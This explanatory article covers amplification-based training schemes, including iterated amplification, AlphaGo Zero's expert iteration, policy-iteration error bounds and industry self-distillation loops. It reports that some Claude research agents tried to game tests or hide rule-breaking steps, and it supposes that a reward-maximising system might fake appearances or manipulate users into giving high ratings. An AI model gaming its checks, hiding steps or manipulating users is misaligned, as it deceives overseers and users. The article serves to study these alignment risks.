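# Safety properties of amplification-based training schemes for AI systems

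## What does it mean to train a model on its own amplified output?

In amplification-based training schemes, a model supplies the training data for its own successor. Developers let the model spend extra computation on each problem to improve on its quick first attempts, then train a new model to give the better answers straight away. They can repeat both steps with each new model. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way in 2017, without any human games, and developers of large language models have since described similar loops. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a version called iterated amplification, or iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), as a route to AI systems that are both very capable and safe.

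Each round of training changes a policy, which is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action or output, such as a move in Go or a piece of text. Here the policy is a trained neural network. Amplification is any procedure that gets better output from a model by using more computation, for instance by calling it many times on parts of a task. The model together with this deliberation procedure is called the amplified model, and it acts as the teacher for one round. Distillation means training a model, called the student, to produce directly what a slower or better-informed process produced. The overseer is the human or program that directs the deliberation or judges its results.

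With A(n) for the model after n rounds, the whole loop fits on one line:

A(n+1) = Distill(Amplify(A(n)))

In the simplest kind of distillation, developers draw a question x from a large collection, run the amplified model (the teacher) on it to get an answer y, and adjust the student's parameters θ to minimize the average of −log P_θ(y | x). This raises the probability that the student gives the teacher's answer when it sees only the question. The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so training pushes the student towards the teacher's wrong answers just as hard as towards its right ones.

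Suppose a family asks a language model for a week of dinners that costs under £80, contains no nuts and uses up what is in the fridge. A(0) writes a plan in one go, but it costs £95 and one of the sauces contains almonds. An overseer amplifies the model by splitting the task among copies of A(0). One suggests dishes that use the leftovers, a second checks each dish for nuts and a third prices the ingredients, and the overseer puts a plan together from their replies. Each job is easy enough for A(0), so the finished plan is better, though it takes twenty calls to the model instead of one. The overseer does the same for thousands of other families and trains A(1) to predict the finished plan from the request alone. In the next round, copies of A(1) do the smaller jobs. Since a decent weekly plan now takes a single call, she can use it as one piece of something larger, such as a term of school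 lunches. But if A(0) wrongly classes korma as free of nuts, every copy does too, and the mistake goes into A(1)'s training data unless the overseer catches it.

### Four ways to amplify

The dinner plan splits a question into parts, which is the central method of *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018). The overseer picks a subquestion, a copy of the model answers it, and the overseer picks the next one based on that answer. After a fixed number of steps, the overseer composes the final answer. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a computer network. A person could divide the job into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The method assumes that people can see how to break a task up and can do the smallest pieces themselves, such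 as deciding whether one line of a log file looks suspicious.

A model can also think longer about a problem without dividing it. Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) describes a policy that updates a workspace of notes and could be run repeatedly on the same problem. Today's reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, do something similar. According to *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* (2025), the accuracy of OpenAI's o1 on AIME, an American school mathematics contest, rose linearly with the logarithm of the computation spent on answering. Each further gain of the same size therefore multiplies the cost of answering, which is a good commercial reason to distil the result into a new model.

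A cruder form of amplification is to sample many answers and select among them. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which describes a vision-language model for agents in the physical world, samples four attempts at each question and allows an attempt into the training data only if its final answer passes an automatic check. Sampling would add little without the check, so the improvement depends on how reliable the check is. When there is no answer key, the check is usually done by another model, which has its own faults.

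A model can be amplified by adding context to its prompt, which needs hardly any extra deliberation. In self-distillation, the model with the extra context is the teacher, and the student, which is the same model without that context, learns to answer as the teacher would. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) used feedback on the model's own attempt as the extra context. *MulFeRL* (2026), which runs this method for comparison, describes how it works. The teacher reads the question, the attempt and the feedback, then assigns new probabilities to each token in that same attempt, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. *Weaken to Strengthen* (2026) instead uses the original model as the stronger of the two and creates a weaker one by storing its weights at lower precision or deleting some of them. It then trains on the contrast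 between the two models, with no extra information.

### Why anyone proposed it

The safety case for the loop depends on a distinction between what a system is trying to do and how well it can do it. Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) calls an AI system aligned with a person H if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". By this definition, an assistant who buys apples because it thinks H likes them is aligned even if H prefers oranges. Knowing H's tastes better would make it a better assistant, but not a more aligned one. Christiano concedes that the definition is very imprecise, since nobody has settled what it means for a trained network to try to do something. It is still useful here because a round of training could improve a system's ability while damaging its aims, and a test of ability alone would not detect the damage.

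Developers had two standard ways to teach a system a task without a ready-made score. They could have it imitate people, which keeps its behaviour within a familiar range but also keeps its ability near that of the people it copies. Or they could write down a reward and let the system work out how to maximise it, which doesn't limit its ability in this way, but the reward is nearly always a stand-in for the real goal. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user satisfaction, which is easy to measure and usually goes along with long-term benefit to society. A system that maximised it hard enough might keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

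Current systems occasionally exploit scores. Digital Trends' *Anthropic just showed an early version of self-improving AI* reports that Anthropic found cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs (about 2.4 per cent) in which its Claude models researched how to improve other models' behaviour. Some of the agents tried to game the tests or hide steps that broke the rules. This rate comes from monitored runs on tests whose results Anthropic could check.

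For some tasks, no one can demonstrate what to do or judge a single attempt with confidence. Christiano and colleagues distinguish training signals that an algorithm can compute (who won a game) from those a human can give (what an image shows, whether a car is driving well), and call the rest beyond human scale. Designing a transit system and managing the security of a large network fall into this last group. Learning from the outcomes of such tasks would be very slow because they can take years to appear.

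Christiano's iterated amplification scheme is meant to overcome the limit that imitation places on a model's ability, without anyone having to write down a reward. The student learns only by imitating a team of model copies directed by a human, and the team gets stronger each round. The argument for safety has the form of a proof by induction. If the initial model A(0) is aligned, amplifying an aligned model gives an aligned team, and distilling an aligned team gives an aligned student, then the model after n rounds, A(n), is aligned for every n, however capable it becomes. Expert iteration, the method behind AlphaGo Zero, has the same two steps but uses an external objective, a measure of success that does not depend on the model's own judgement, such as who won the game. Iterated amplification has no external objective, so what counts as a good answer is implicit in how the overseer divides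 questions and combines the replies.

### Where such loops occur in practice

Most of the loops that language-model developers have described use reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training favours those that earn reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known case. The Chinese company DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero, whose reasoning was strong but hard to read and mixed several languages. Its engineers filtered R1-Zero's reasoning, had people correct it, and used the result as part of the starting data for a second model, which they trained further with reinforcement learning. They then sampled from this second model, kept the good answers, and trained once more. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), this last round started again from the original base model, so it reused the second model's text but not its weights. The textbook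 *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the final collection held about 800,000 samples, roughly three quarters of them reasoning problems. It lists Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B among those that followed the recipe.

Other developers run the cycle on purpose. *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes reinforcement learning that runs until progress flattens or a set number of steps has passed. The improved model's responses then replace the original starting data, a better starting model is trained on them, and reinforcement learning resumes with harder tasks. *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar cycle, but when a learned reward model scores a sampled answer above the reference answer in the training set, the sample replaces the reference. Over several rounds, the data can therefore drift from what its compilers wrote towards what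 the reward model scores highly. In *ReSAIL* (2026), a study of AI agents, each of three cycles starts with the latest model collecting a fresh set of task attempts to learn from. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) studies recursive self-distillation, in which each self-distilled model becomes the next teacher.

These cases stretch the word "amplification", because reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, while splitting a question or thinking longer does not. Much of the reward also comes from answers that a program can check. The DeepSeek and GLM loops are therefore closer to expert iteration than to Christiano's scheme, and their success is weak evidence of how a loop would behave without a score. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes distillation with no cycle. The developers trained separate experts for mathematics, coding and other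 fields, then merged them into one student that learned from the experts' evaluations of its own samples.

What OpenAI does with its reasoning models is less clear. A commenter on *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* conjectured that much of the point of o1 was to generate training data for its successor, o3, with each problem o1 solved becoming a training example. This is a plausible explanation for how quickly the models improved, but it is an outsider's inference.

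In the loop above, people design the training and the model contributes data. This is different from the recursive self-improvement that has been in the news, which in the strong sense means AI systems that design their own successors. The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) notes that the companies define the phrase in different ways.

One company, Deep Cogito, says it trains its models by Christiano's method. Its *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) announced a family of open models trained with "Iterated Distillation and Amplification", which the company calls an alignment strategy whose results are not limited by the overseer's intelligence. The amplification step uses techniques such as chains of thought, checking answers and sampling several responses. The company says the method works in all domains, including those without checkable answers.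 *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) added that the largest model matched a recent version of DeepSeek R1 with reasoning chains 60 per cent shorter, and that the company's eight models together had cost less than $3.5 million. By August 2026 the company was combining the method with reinforcement learning that grades individual reasoning steps, according to SiliconANGLE's *Deep Cogito raises $43M to develop self-improving AI models* (2026).

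Anyone can download the models, so outsiders can test the company's claims about their performance and the length of their reasoning chains, but they have only the company's word for the training method and its cost. The European Open Source AI Index (2026), which records how open AI releases are, found a blog post for version 2.1 of the largest model, no peer-reviewed paper, and a code repository without training code. In its posts, Deep Cogito also doesn't mention a human who divides questions and combines answers, which is the part of Christiano's scheme that was meant to preserve the human's aims. The evidence it offers there is benchmark scores, which measure the models' ability rather than their alignment.

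### Six properties

Supporters have claimed or hoped that these loops have six properties relevant to safety. Each property describes the sequence A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on, and a loop can have some of them without the others.

- Stable training means that the sequence settles down, without collapsing or swinging back and forth, even though the teacher changes every round. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* describes the hoped-for end state as a fixed point, a policy that further amplification no longer changes. A fixed point need not be a good policy.
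- Improvement in every round means that A(n+1) does the task better than A(n). Distillation usually loses something, so the gain from amplifying has to exceed the loss from distilling.
- Correction of the system's own errors is a stronger demand. The average can rise while a particular mistake, like the one about korma, survives every round. A self-correcting loop finds such mistakes and removes them, without someone outside having to point them out.
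- Preservation of aims is the inductive step in Christiano's argument: if A(n) is aligned, so is A(n+1). It can fail in amplification, when well-meaning copies add up to a system that pursues something else, or in distillation, when the student matches the teacher's answers for different reasons.
- Worst-case reliability concerns the single most harmful output on any input, including rare inputs and those an adversary has chosen. The distillation formula above minimises an average, and a good average is compatible with a disastrous exception.
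- Reasoning open to inspection means that a person can read the steps that led to an answer and find the faulty one. The overseer in the dinner example has such a record in her questions and the copies' replies. A(1), which learned only to map requests to finished plans, leaves none.

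## How does expert iteration work?

Two groups developed expert iteration independently in 2017. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) applied it to the board game Hex, and *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) presented AlphaGo Zero. A network can learn quickly by imitating a strong player, but only if one is available. Anthony and colleagues created one by combining the network they were training with a search. They compare the network to a human player's intuition and the search to slow, deliberate analysis.

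They call the network the apprentice and the network-guided search the expert, which correspond to the student and the amplified model. One round has four steps:

1. The current network plays games against itself without searching, and the program saves positions from these games.
2. From each saved position, the program runs a long search guided by the network and records how strongly the search favoured each move.
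3. A new network learns to predict those preferences from the position alone.
4. The new network takes over as the guide, which makes the next search stronger.

The new network learns by copying the search, so the search limits how good the network can get in each round. How fast the network improves therefore depends on how far the search outplays the unaided network and how much of that advantage the new network picks up. Step 2 takes most of the computing time, but many machines can share the work because each position is a separate job.

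Having the network play the games in step 1 matters because a network that has seen only an expert's positions can do badly once a mistake takes it somewhere the expert would never have gone. DAgger, an imitation-learning algorithm that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, addresses this by training the learner on states it visits itself. The expert supplies the right action for each state, and the learner trains on these new answers together with all the earlier ones. Anthony and colleagues' "online" version of expert iteration also keeps its old data, and it would reduce to DAgger if its expert never improved.

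### How the network guides the search

Both programs use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree with the current position at the root and possible moves as branches. In the plain version, each simulation starts at the root and repeatedly follows the move with the highest score:

UCT(s, a) = r(s, a) / n(s, a) + c √( log n(s) / n(s, a) )

Here n(s) is the number of simulations that have passed through position s, n(s, a) is the number that then took move a, and r(s, a) is the total reward from those simulations. The first term is the move's average result. The second is large for moves that the search has rarely tried, and the constant c sets its weight. When a simulation reaches a position outside the tree, it adds that position and plays random moves until the game ends (a rollout). The program then uses the result to update the totals for every move along the path. After a fixed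 number of simulations, it plays the move with the most visits.

The network's move probabilities can guide which moves the search explores first. Anthony and colleagues add a bonus of 100 × π(a|s) / (n(s, a) + 1) to the score, where π(a|s) is the probability that the network gives to move a. The bonus shrinks as visits accumulate, so results gradually outweigh the network's initial probabilities. The network can also estimate the value of a position, which is how likely the player to move is to win from there. With a good estimate, a simulation doesn't have to reach the end of the game to be informative. The Hex program averages this estimate with the rollout result, while AlphaGo Zero uses no rollouts.

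AlphaGo Zero scores a move as Q(s, a) + c P(s, a) √N / (1 + N(s, a)). Q is the average evaluation below that move, P is the probability the network gives the move, N(s, a) is the number of visits to the move, and N is the total number of visits to all moves from that position.

### One position in numbers

Suppose a position has three legal moves and the program runs 100 simulations from it.

| Move | Network's probability | Visits in the search | Training target |
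|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 10 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.3 | 85 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.2 | 5 | 0.05 |

The search tries A first because it has the largest bonus. Simulations through A turn out badly and those through B turn out well, so most of the remaining visits go to B. Dividing each visit count by 100 gives the training target.

AlphaGo Zero's formula gives a rough estimate of how much better B looked than A. With c = 1, the final bonuses are 0.45 for A, 0.03 for B and 0.33 for C. Each simulation follows the highest total, which keeps the three totals roughly level, so B's average evaluation must be about 0.4 above A's, on a scale where a win counts +1 and a loss −1. C's must also be slightly above A's, yet C got half as many visits because the network had rated it lower. The target therefore reflects the search's evaluations and, in part, the old network's ratings.

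Training then minimises the loss −(0.10 log p_A + 0.85 log p_B + 0.05 log p_C), where the p's are the new network's probabilities. The old probabilities give a loss of 1.17. The lowest possible loss is 0.52, reached when the network's probabilities equal the target. In the next round, a search from this position would start with B.

A simpler target would assign 1 to B, the move the search chose, and 0 to the others. Anthony and colleagues give two reasons for preferring visit shares. First, if two moves are about equally good, the search visits them about equally often, so the network is penalized only slightly for picking one over the other. Training can then focus on positions where the choice matters. Second, visit shares preserve information that later searches will need about moves the current search rejects. With a single-move target, training would push A and C towards zero probability,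 and future searches would rarely explore them.

They tested the two targets on 100,000 positions from plain MCTS. The networks were almost equally good at predicting the search's move, with errors of 47.7 per cent for visit shares and 47.0 per cent for the chosen move. But the network trained on visit shares was stronger by 50 Elo points, give or take 13, and a 50-point lead means winning about 57 per cent of games. Three further batches of 100,000 positions, collected by the DAgger method, added another 120 points. The resulting network, which doesn't search, won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from, which ran 10,000 simulations a move.

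### Results in Hex

In Hex, players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagons, one trying to connect the north and south edges and the other the west and east. Anthony and colleagues used a 9×9 board. When they put their best imitation network back into the search, the guided search won 97 per cent of games against plain MCTS with the same 10,000 simulations. The network made the search about twice as slow, so a fairer comparison would give plain MCTS twice as many simulations, but this doubling gave it a win rate of only 56 per cent against the original version.

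They then compared the full loop with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm that doesn't use search. REINFORCE makes moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. DeepMind had used the same approach in an earlier version of AlphaGo. Both methods started from the same imitation network, and results were averaged over five runs. Expert iteration produced stronger networks sooner, improved in every round, and varied little between runs. However, the basic version had only three rounds of 243,000 positions each, so the steady improvement was observed only over a short period. The online versions, which updated the network more often and reused old data, did better still.

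Anthony and colleagues suggest that the stability came from the search. A network that learns only from the results of self-play can pick up tricks that work against the current version of itself. A search considers several possible replies to each move, so it's more likely to find one that defeats such a trick.

A longer run trained networks on about 550,000 positions using move probabilities alone, then added value estimates and generated about 7.4 million more positions. This gave much better results than continuing without value estimates for the same time. Later networks, playing without search, comfortably beat the full searches used as teachers earlier in training.

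The finished program played MoHex 1.0, a Hex program with hand-written rules for proving that certain moves are inferior. It won 75.3 per cent of games when both used 10,000 simulations, 59.3 per cent when MoHex used 100,000, and 55.6 per cent when MoHex had four seconds a move, over six times as long as its opponent had. MoHex 1.0's successor was about 250 Elo points stronger on a larger board, and Anthony and colleagues didn't claim that their program surpassed it.

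Two of the same researchers' questions were how much the choice of search matters and whether it can be something other than a tree. Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues (2019) answered both in *Policy Gradient Search*. They ran the loop with three different searches, and the differences in quality compounded over training because a better search gave a better network, which improved the search further. An agent trained with their new search, which adjusts a network during play and builds no tree, beat MoHex 2.0 on the 9×9 board. They also measured how much tree search added to networks from three stages of one run: 481 Elo points near the start, 244 about halfway and 171 at the end. The scales aren't strictly comparable because each stage had its own tournament, but a shrinking gain is what one would expect if the network were approaching a fixed point.

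### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero uses one network with two outputs: move probabilities p and a value v. It starts with random weights and knows nothing about Go except the rules and the symmetry of the board. The search plays both sides of each training game, whereas in the Hex program the unaided network chose the positions. It runs 1,600 simulations a move, which takes about 0.4 seconds. For every position, the program stores the search's visit shares π and the eventual result z, which is +1 if the player to move won and −1 if they lost. Training minimises

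(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term moves the value estimate towards the result, and the second moves the probabilities towards the visit shares. The third penalizes large weights θ, which reduces overfitting.

DeepMind added two safeguards. First, it added random noise to the network's move probabilities at the root of each search, so that every legal move had a chance of being tried, even one the network had rated very unlikely. Second, it tested each new network before using it to generate training data. The new network played 400 games against the best network so far, both with search, and replaced it only if it won more than 55 per cent. A network of equal strength would pass this test by luck about once in fifty attempts. Anthony and colleagues left out such a test because it would have required too much computation, and found that they didn't need it in Hex.

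After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. After 40 days and 29 million games, a version with a larger network beat AlphaGo Master, which had learned partly from human games, by 89 to 11. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design as the three-day version on human games. That network was better at predicting professional players' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of training.

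Silver and colleagues report that learning progressed smoothly, without the oscillations or forgetting that earlier research had led people to expect. The loop could keep improving even though each student captured only part of its teacher's strength. After 40 days, the network alone had an Elo rating of 3,055, compared with 5,185 when it used five seconds of search per move.

### When must a round improve the policy?

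Silver and colleagues describe their algorithm as approximate policy iteration. Policy iteration, which dates from 1960 or earlier, alternates between evaluating the current policy and improving it. Evaluation computes the expected return from each state, where the return is the sum of all future rewards. Usually a reward t steps away is multiplied by g^t, where the discount g is between 0 and 1.

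Write V(s) for the return from state s under the current policy, and Q(s, a) for the return from taking action a once and then going back to that policy. A new policy π′ is at least as good as the old one from every state if

Σ_a π′(a|s) Q(s, a) ≥ V(s) for every state s.

The condition means that using π′ for one step and then reverting to the original policy never lowers the expected return. Using π′ for a second step therefore doesn't lower it either, wherever the first step led, and the same is true of every later step. The standard way to satisfy the condition is to pick the action with the highest Q in each state, which is called the greedy choice.

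If the values are exact, the search makes the greedy choice in every state, and the new network reproduces that choice everywhere, then a round of expert iteration must improve the policy or leave an optimal one unchanged. Bertsekas (2011) states in *Pathologies of Approximate Policy Iteration in Dynamic Programming* that exact policy iteration improves the policy every round and reaches an optimal one in finitely many rounds. Go has far too many positions for any of these conditions to hold exactly.

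*Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2018) identified a further difficulty with looking several moves ahead. With exact values, switching completely to the policy that a multi-step search recommends always improves on a policy that isn't yet optimal, but switching partly may make things worse. In the paper's tightrope example, a hesitant walker stays off the rope and scores 0, while a confident walker follows the best policy by stepping on and crossing. Someone who follows the confident policy only half the time may step onto the rope and then hesitate, which can be worse than staying off it.

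In a simplified version of the tightrope example, crossing scores 1, falling scores −2, and staying off the rope scores 0. The walker steps on with probability 0.5, then crosses or falls with equal probability, so the expected score is 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2) = −0.25, which is worse than staying off.

Looking only one step ahead avoids the problem. Because a hesitant walker who gets onto the rope will fall, a one-step search recommends staying off for now. It also recommends that anyone already on the rope keep walking. Once the policy follows that second recommendation, the next round can safely recommend stepping on. Efroni and colleagues prove that any partial move towards the one-step recommendation improves a policy that isn't optimal. When the search looks a fixed two or more steps ahead, only a complete switch to its recommendation guarantees improvement in every problem.

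Expert iteration uses a multi-step search, and a student usually learns only part of what its teacher does, so this theorem is a reason not to assume improvement. But it describes the worst case, and a half-trained network isn't exactly a random mixture of two policies. The Hex runs showed no such setbacks. Efroni and colleagues' remedy is to accept the multi-step recommendation only where it passes a one-step check, and otherwise take the one-step choice.

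### How much can errors cost in the long run?

The classical bound on approximate policy iteration goes back to a 1996 book by Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis. Let e be the largest error in the estimated value of any state, and d the largest amount by which the new policy falls short of the greedy choice under those estimates. After enough rounds, the return from any state is below the best possible by at most

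(d + 2ge) / (1 − g)²

The derivation starts by bounding the loss from one decision. If the value estimate is too high by e for one next state and too low by e for another, a choice can look better than it is by 2e, or 2ge after one step of discounting. Adding the improvement error d gives d + 2ge. A policy may repeat such a mistake at every step, so a single round can make it worse than the previous policy by at most (d + 2ge)/(1 − g) in total discounted value. Each round also multiplies the remaining gap to the optimum by g while adding up to this much loss, and summing over rounds gives the second factor of 1/(1 − g).

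*Model-free Low-Rank Reinforcement Learning via Leveraged Entry-wise Matrix Estimation* (2024) proves a variant for estimated action values. The gap after t rounds is at most g^t times the initial gap plus 2e/(1 − g)², where e is now the error in those estimates. The first part disappears as training continues and the second remains. *The Role of Lookahead and Approximate Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) includes both kinds of error and allows the search to look H steps ahead. Its long-run bound is

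(d + 2g^H e) / ((1 − g)(1 − g^H))

which becomes the classical formula when H = 1.

If g = 0.9, d = e = 0.01, and rewards are between 0 and 1, returns can reach 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The classical bound is (0.01 + 0.018)/0.01 = 2.8, so errors of one hundredth could reduce the return by more than a quarter of its maximum. With ten steps of lookahead, the bound falls to about 0.26, because the search relies on value estimates only at the end of the ten steps. This is a good argument for deep search if d stays at 0.01, but keeping it there is harder when the search has to plan ten steps correctly. With g = 0.99 and one step of lookahead, the bound is 298, which is uninformative because returns can't exceed 100.

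Bertsekas's survey *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that such bounds are often conservative, and that a few rounds usually bring most of the improvement. It also gives a smaller bound, 2ge/(1 − g), for cases where evaluation is the only source of error and the policy eventually stops changing. In the example this is 0.18, against 1.8 if the policy keeps changing. But *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs* (2013) describes how approximate policy iteration can cycle through a set of policies indefinitely without finding the best one. This can happen if errors in evaluating one policy make a second look better, while errors in evaluating the second make the first look better.

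Tetris may be a practical example. According to Bertsekas's 2011 slides, approximate policy iteration and several other methods averaged between 3,000 and 6,000 points, while random search found policies that scored 600,000 to 900,000. *Approximate Policy Iteration* (Bertsekas, 2010), an earlier survey, suggested that oscillation between poor policies might be responsible for the low scores. Oscillation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since methods that don't alternate between evaluation and improvement scored just as poorly.

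The bound also requires the error to be small in every state. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this because it minimises an average error, such as the mean squared error in AlphaGo Zero. *Approximate dynamic programming with (min,+) linear function approximation for Markov decision processes* (2014) points out this mismatch and concludes that approximate policy iteration can't guarantee an improvement at each step.

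The formula gives no finite bound for Go, because a win is worth the same however long it takes, so g = 1 and the denominator is zero. *Performance Bounds for Policy-Based Average Reward Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) derives finite bounds for another setting without discounting, where the aim is a high average reward per step, but there too part of the loss remains however many rounds are run. This theory therefore does not predict AlphaGo Zero's smooth progress, which is an experimental finding.

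### What the rules of the game contribute

All of these results assume that the rewards are right. In Go and Hex they are, because the rules score every finished game correctly, whatever value the network had given the position. AlphaGo Zero's training games use Tromp–Taylor scoring, which gives a definite result even when players stop before settling all the boundaries, while human scoring conventions sometimes don't.

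Suppose the network gives a position a value of 0.9, almost a certain win, and the player to move goes on to lose. The result z is −1, so the squared error is (−1 − 0.9)² = 3.61, and training pushes the estimate down sharply. If players keep losing from similar positions, the estimate keeps falling. The game's result is an external objective because the network can't change it by giving the position a high value.

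The move probabilities depend less directly on the game's result. They are trained to match the share of visits the search gives each move, and most of AlphaGo Zero's simulations end in one of the network's own value estimates because the program has no rollouts. A bad estimate can therefore skew the search and, through it, the next network, unless deeper search or the results of later games correct it. The Hex program's search uses rollouts, which play to the end of the game, where the rules decide the winner, but the random moves along the way make each result noisy.

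Even a correct result only records who won when the program played itself, which can differ from who would have won against the best reply. If both sides overlook that reply, the network learns the wrong value for the position, which can make the program vulnerable to the attacks on Go programs discussed later.

DeepMind let the network's evaluation replace the actual result of a game in one case. To save computation, AlphaGo Zero resigned training games that it rated as clearly lost, but a wrong resignation would have put a false result into the data. DeepMind therefore had the program play 10 per cent of games to the end, and used those games to set a resignation threshold that kept the share of resignations in winnable games below 5 per cent.

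## What changes when there is no reward to check against?

Christiano and colleagues designed iterated amplification for questions with no outcome as clear as the result of a Go game. An overseer, H, splits a question among copies of a model, X, and combines their replies. X then learns to give the combined answer directly.

X needs millions of training examples, far more than a person could produce this way. A second model, H′, therefore learns to imitate H. It only has to predict which subquestion H would ask next and how H would combine the replies, which should take much less data than learning to answer whole questions.

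Four processes run in parallel:

1. H answers a sample of questions with X's help, and the training program records every subquestion, reply and final answer.
2. H′ trains on these records to predict H's subquestions and final answers.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers a much larger number of questions with X's help. The program keeps each question and its final answer, but not the subquestions.
4. X trains on these pairs.

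The processes run together because each depends on the others. As X improves, its replies to H differ from those in the earlier records, so H′ has to keep learning how H responds. X also learns from answers that its own replies helped to produce, which could make training unstable. To make training more stable, the program answers subquestions with a copy of X whose weights are a running average over roughly the last 1,000 training batches. A sudden change in X therefore affects its training data only gradually.

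In early experiments, the averaging seemed to make training more stable and didn't noticeably slow learning. AlphaGo Zero's developers had dealt with a similar risk by testing each new network against the best one so far. Averaging is a weaker safeguard because it delays the effect of a bad update without rejecting it. Rejecting an update would require some way to detect that it was bad.

### How skill spreads from small powers to large ones

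One of the test tasks, permutation powering, shows how X can learn answers that nobody gives it. A permutation σ is a rule for reordering a list, like a shuffle that always rearranges the cards in the same way. The expression σ^k(x) means the position, after k shuffles, of a card that started at x. X receives a permutation of up to 64 positions and has to give σ^k(x) in one step, for k up to 63.

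H splits the problem in half:

σ^(2k)(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x))

σ^(2k+1)(x) = σ(σ^k(σ^k(x)))

Suppose a shuffle of eight cards moves them between positions in the cycle 1→3→4→7→2→5→8→6→1. To find where the card at position 1 ends up after twelve shuffles, H asks X where it is after six, and X returns 8. H then asks where a card at position 8 goes in six shuffles, and X returns 2, so the card ends up at position 2. For thirteen shuffles, H would look up one more step and get 5.

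At the start of training, X's replies are random, but H can look up the effect of a single shuffle, and these lookups are always correct. This lets H work out the second and third powers without X. Once X has learned these, H can use its replies to answer for powers 4 to 7. The same process then extends to powers 8 to 15, 16 to 31, and 32 to 63.

X was always less accurate than the amplified model it was imitating. The amplified model was slightly less accurate at each level than X was at the level below, because it needed several correct replies at once. If X answers 99 per cent of questions on six shuffles correctly and its errors are independent, the amplified model will answer about 98 per cent of questions on twelve shuffles correctly. More training at the lower level then raises accuracy at the higher one.

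The trained X doesn't have to use H's method. In the example, every card returns to its starting position after eight shuffles, so X could learn that twelve shuffles have the same effect as four. Christiano and colleagues welcome such shortcuts, because solving a problem in separate pieces is often much less efficient than solving it as a whole.

### Five toy tasks

They tested the scheme on five tasks, each with a hand-written program in the role of H.

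| Task | What X has to find | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | An item's position after k steps | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | The value of a variable defined in terms of others | 6,000 |
| Union find | The label shared by everything connected to a point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all inputs that match a pattern | 10,000 |

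For comparison, they also trained models on the correct answers. Iterated amplification solved all five tasks and was at worst modestly slower than this supervised learning. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, hundreds or thousands of times more than the number of calls iterated amplification made to H. X still had to train on a very large number of examples, but H′ and X produced them.

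Each answer took between three and ten calls to both X and H′, and X trained on it about ten times before the program discarded it. Producing an example therefore took about as much computation as learning from it, which roughly doubled the computation per question.

Training began with small problems and moved to larger ones whenever X could predict at least 85 per cent of the amplified model's answers. Neither this threshold nor the rest of training used correct final answers, which the researchers needed only to measure the results.

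The experiments are good evidence that the loop can be stable and improve without a reward, at least on these tasks. They provide little evidence about whether it would work with a person as H. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that people may find it hard to split a real task, and that a model may have trouble learning how they do it. OpenAI said in its announcement that the team had not yet used a human because that would introduce complications.

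Practice questions were also easier to choose than they would be in real use. X has to practise the questions people care about and every subquestion H might ask along the way. An obvious set of questions covered both for the toy tasks, but the designers would have to work out such a set for something like economic policy.

The experiments also did not test aims or safety. A program that halves the power of a permutation has no intentions that X could preserve or distort, and nobody looked for rare inputs on which X might do something harmful.

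### The two loops compared

| | Expert iteration | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement operator | A search guided by the network | H splits the question and combines replies from copies of X |
| Training target | The search's move preferences and, in AlphaGo Zero, the game's result | The amplified model's final answer |
| Source of truth | The rules that decide who won | H's judgement and any facts H can look up |
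| Fixed point | A policy that more search doesn't change | Answers that H would give again after consulting X |

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator* (Zhang and Parkes, 2023) defines a policy improvement operator as a function that takes any policy and returns one closer to the best possible policy for a given reward. Applying such an operator repeatedly does not always lead to the best policy, although the paper says it will, because each round could close a smaller part of the remaining gap and progress could level off early. A more basic difficulty for iterated amplification is that the definition requires a reward, and without one, "better" can only mean better by H's standards.

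OpenAI says that expert iteration reinforces an existing training signal, while iterated amplification builds one from scratch. "From scratch" is a little strong for the toy tasks, because H always received correct answers to certain basic questions, such as where a single shuffle sends a card. Reliable information comes from the end of the game in Go, but from the smallest questions in iterated amplification, where H's method has to use those answers to work out the answers to larger questions.

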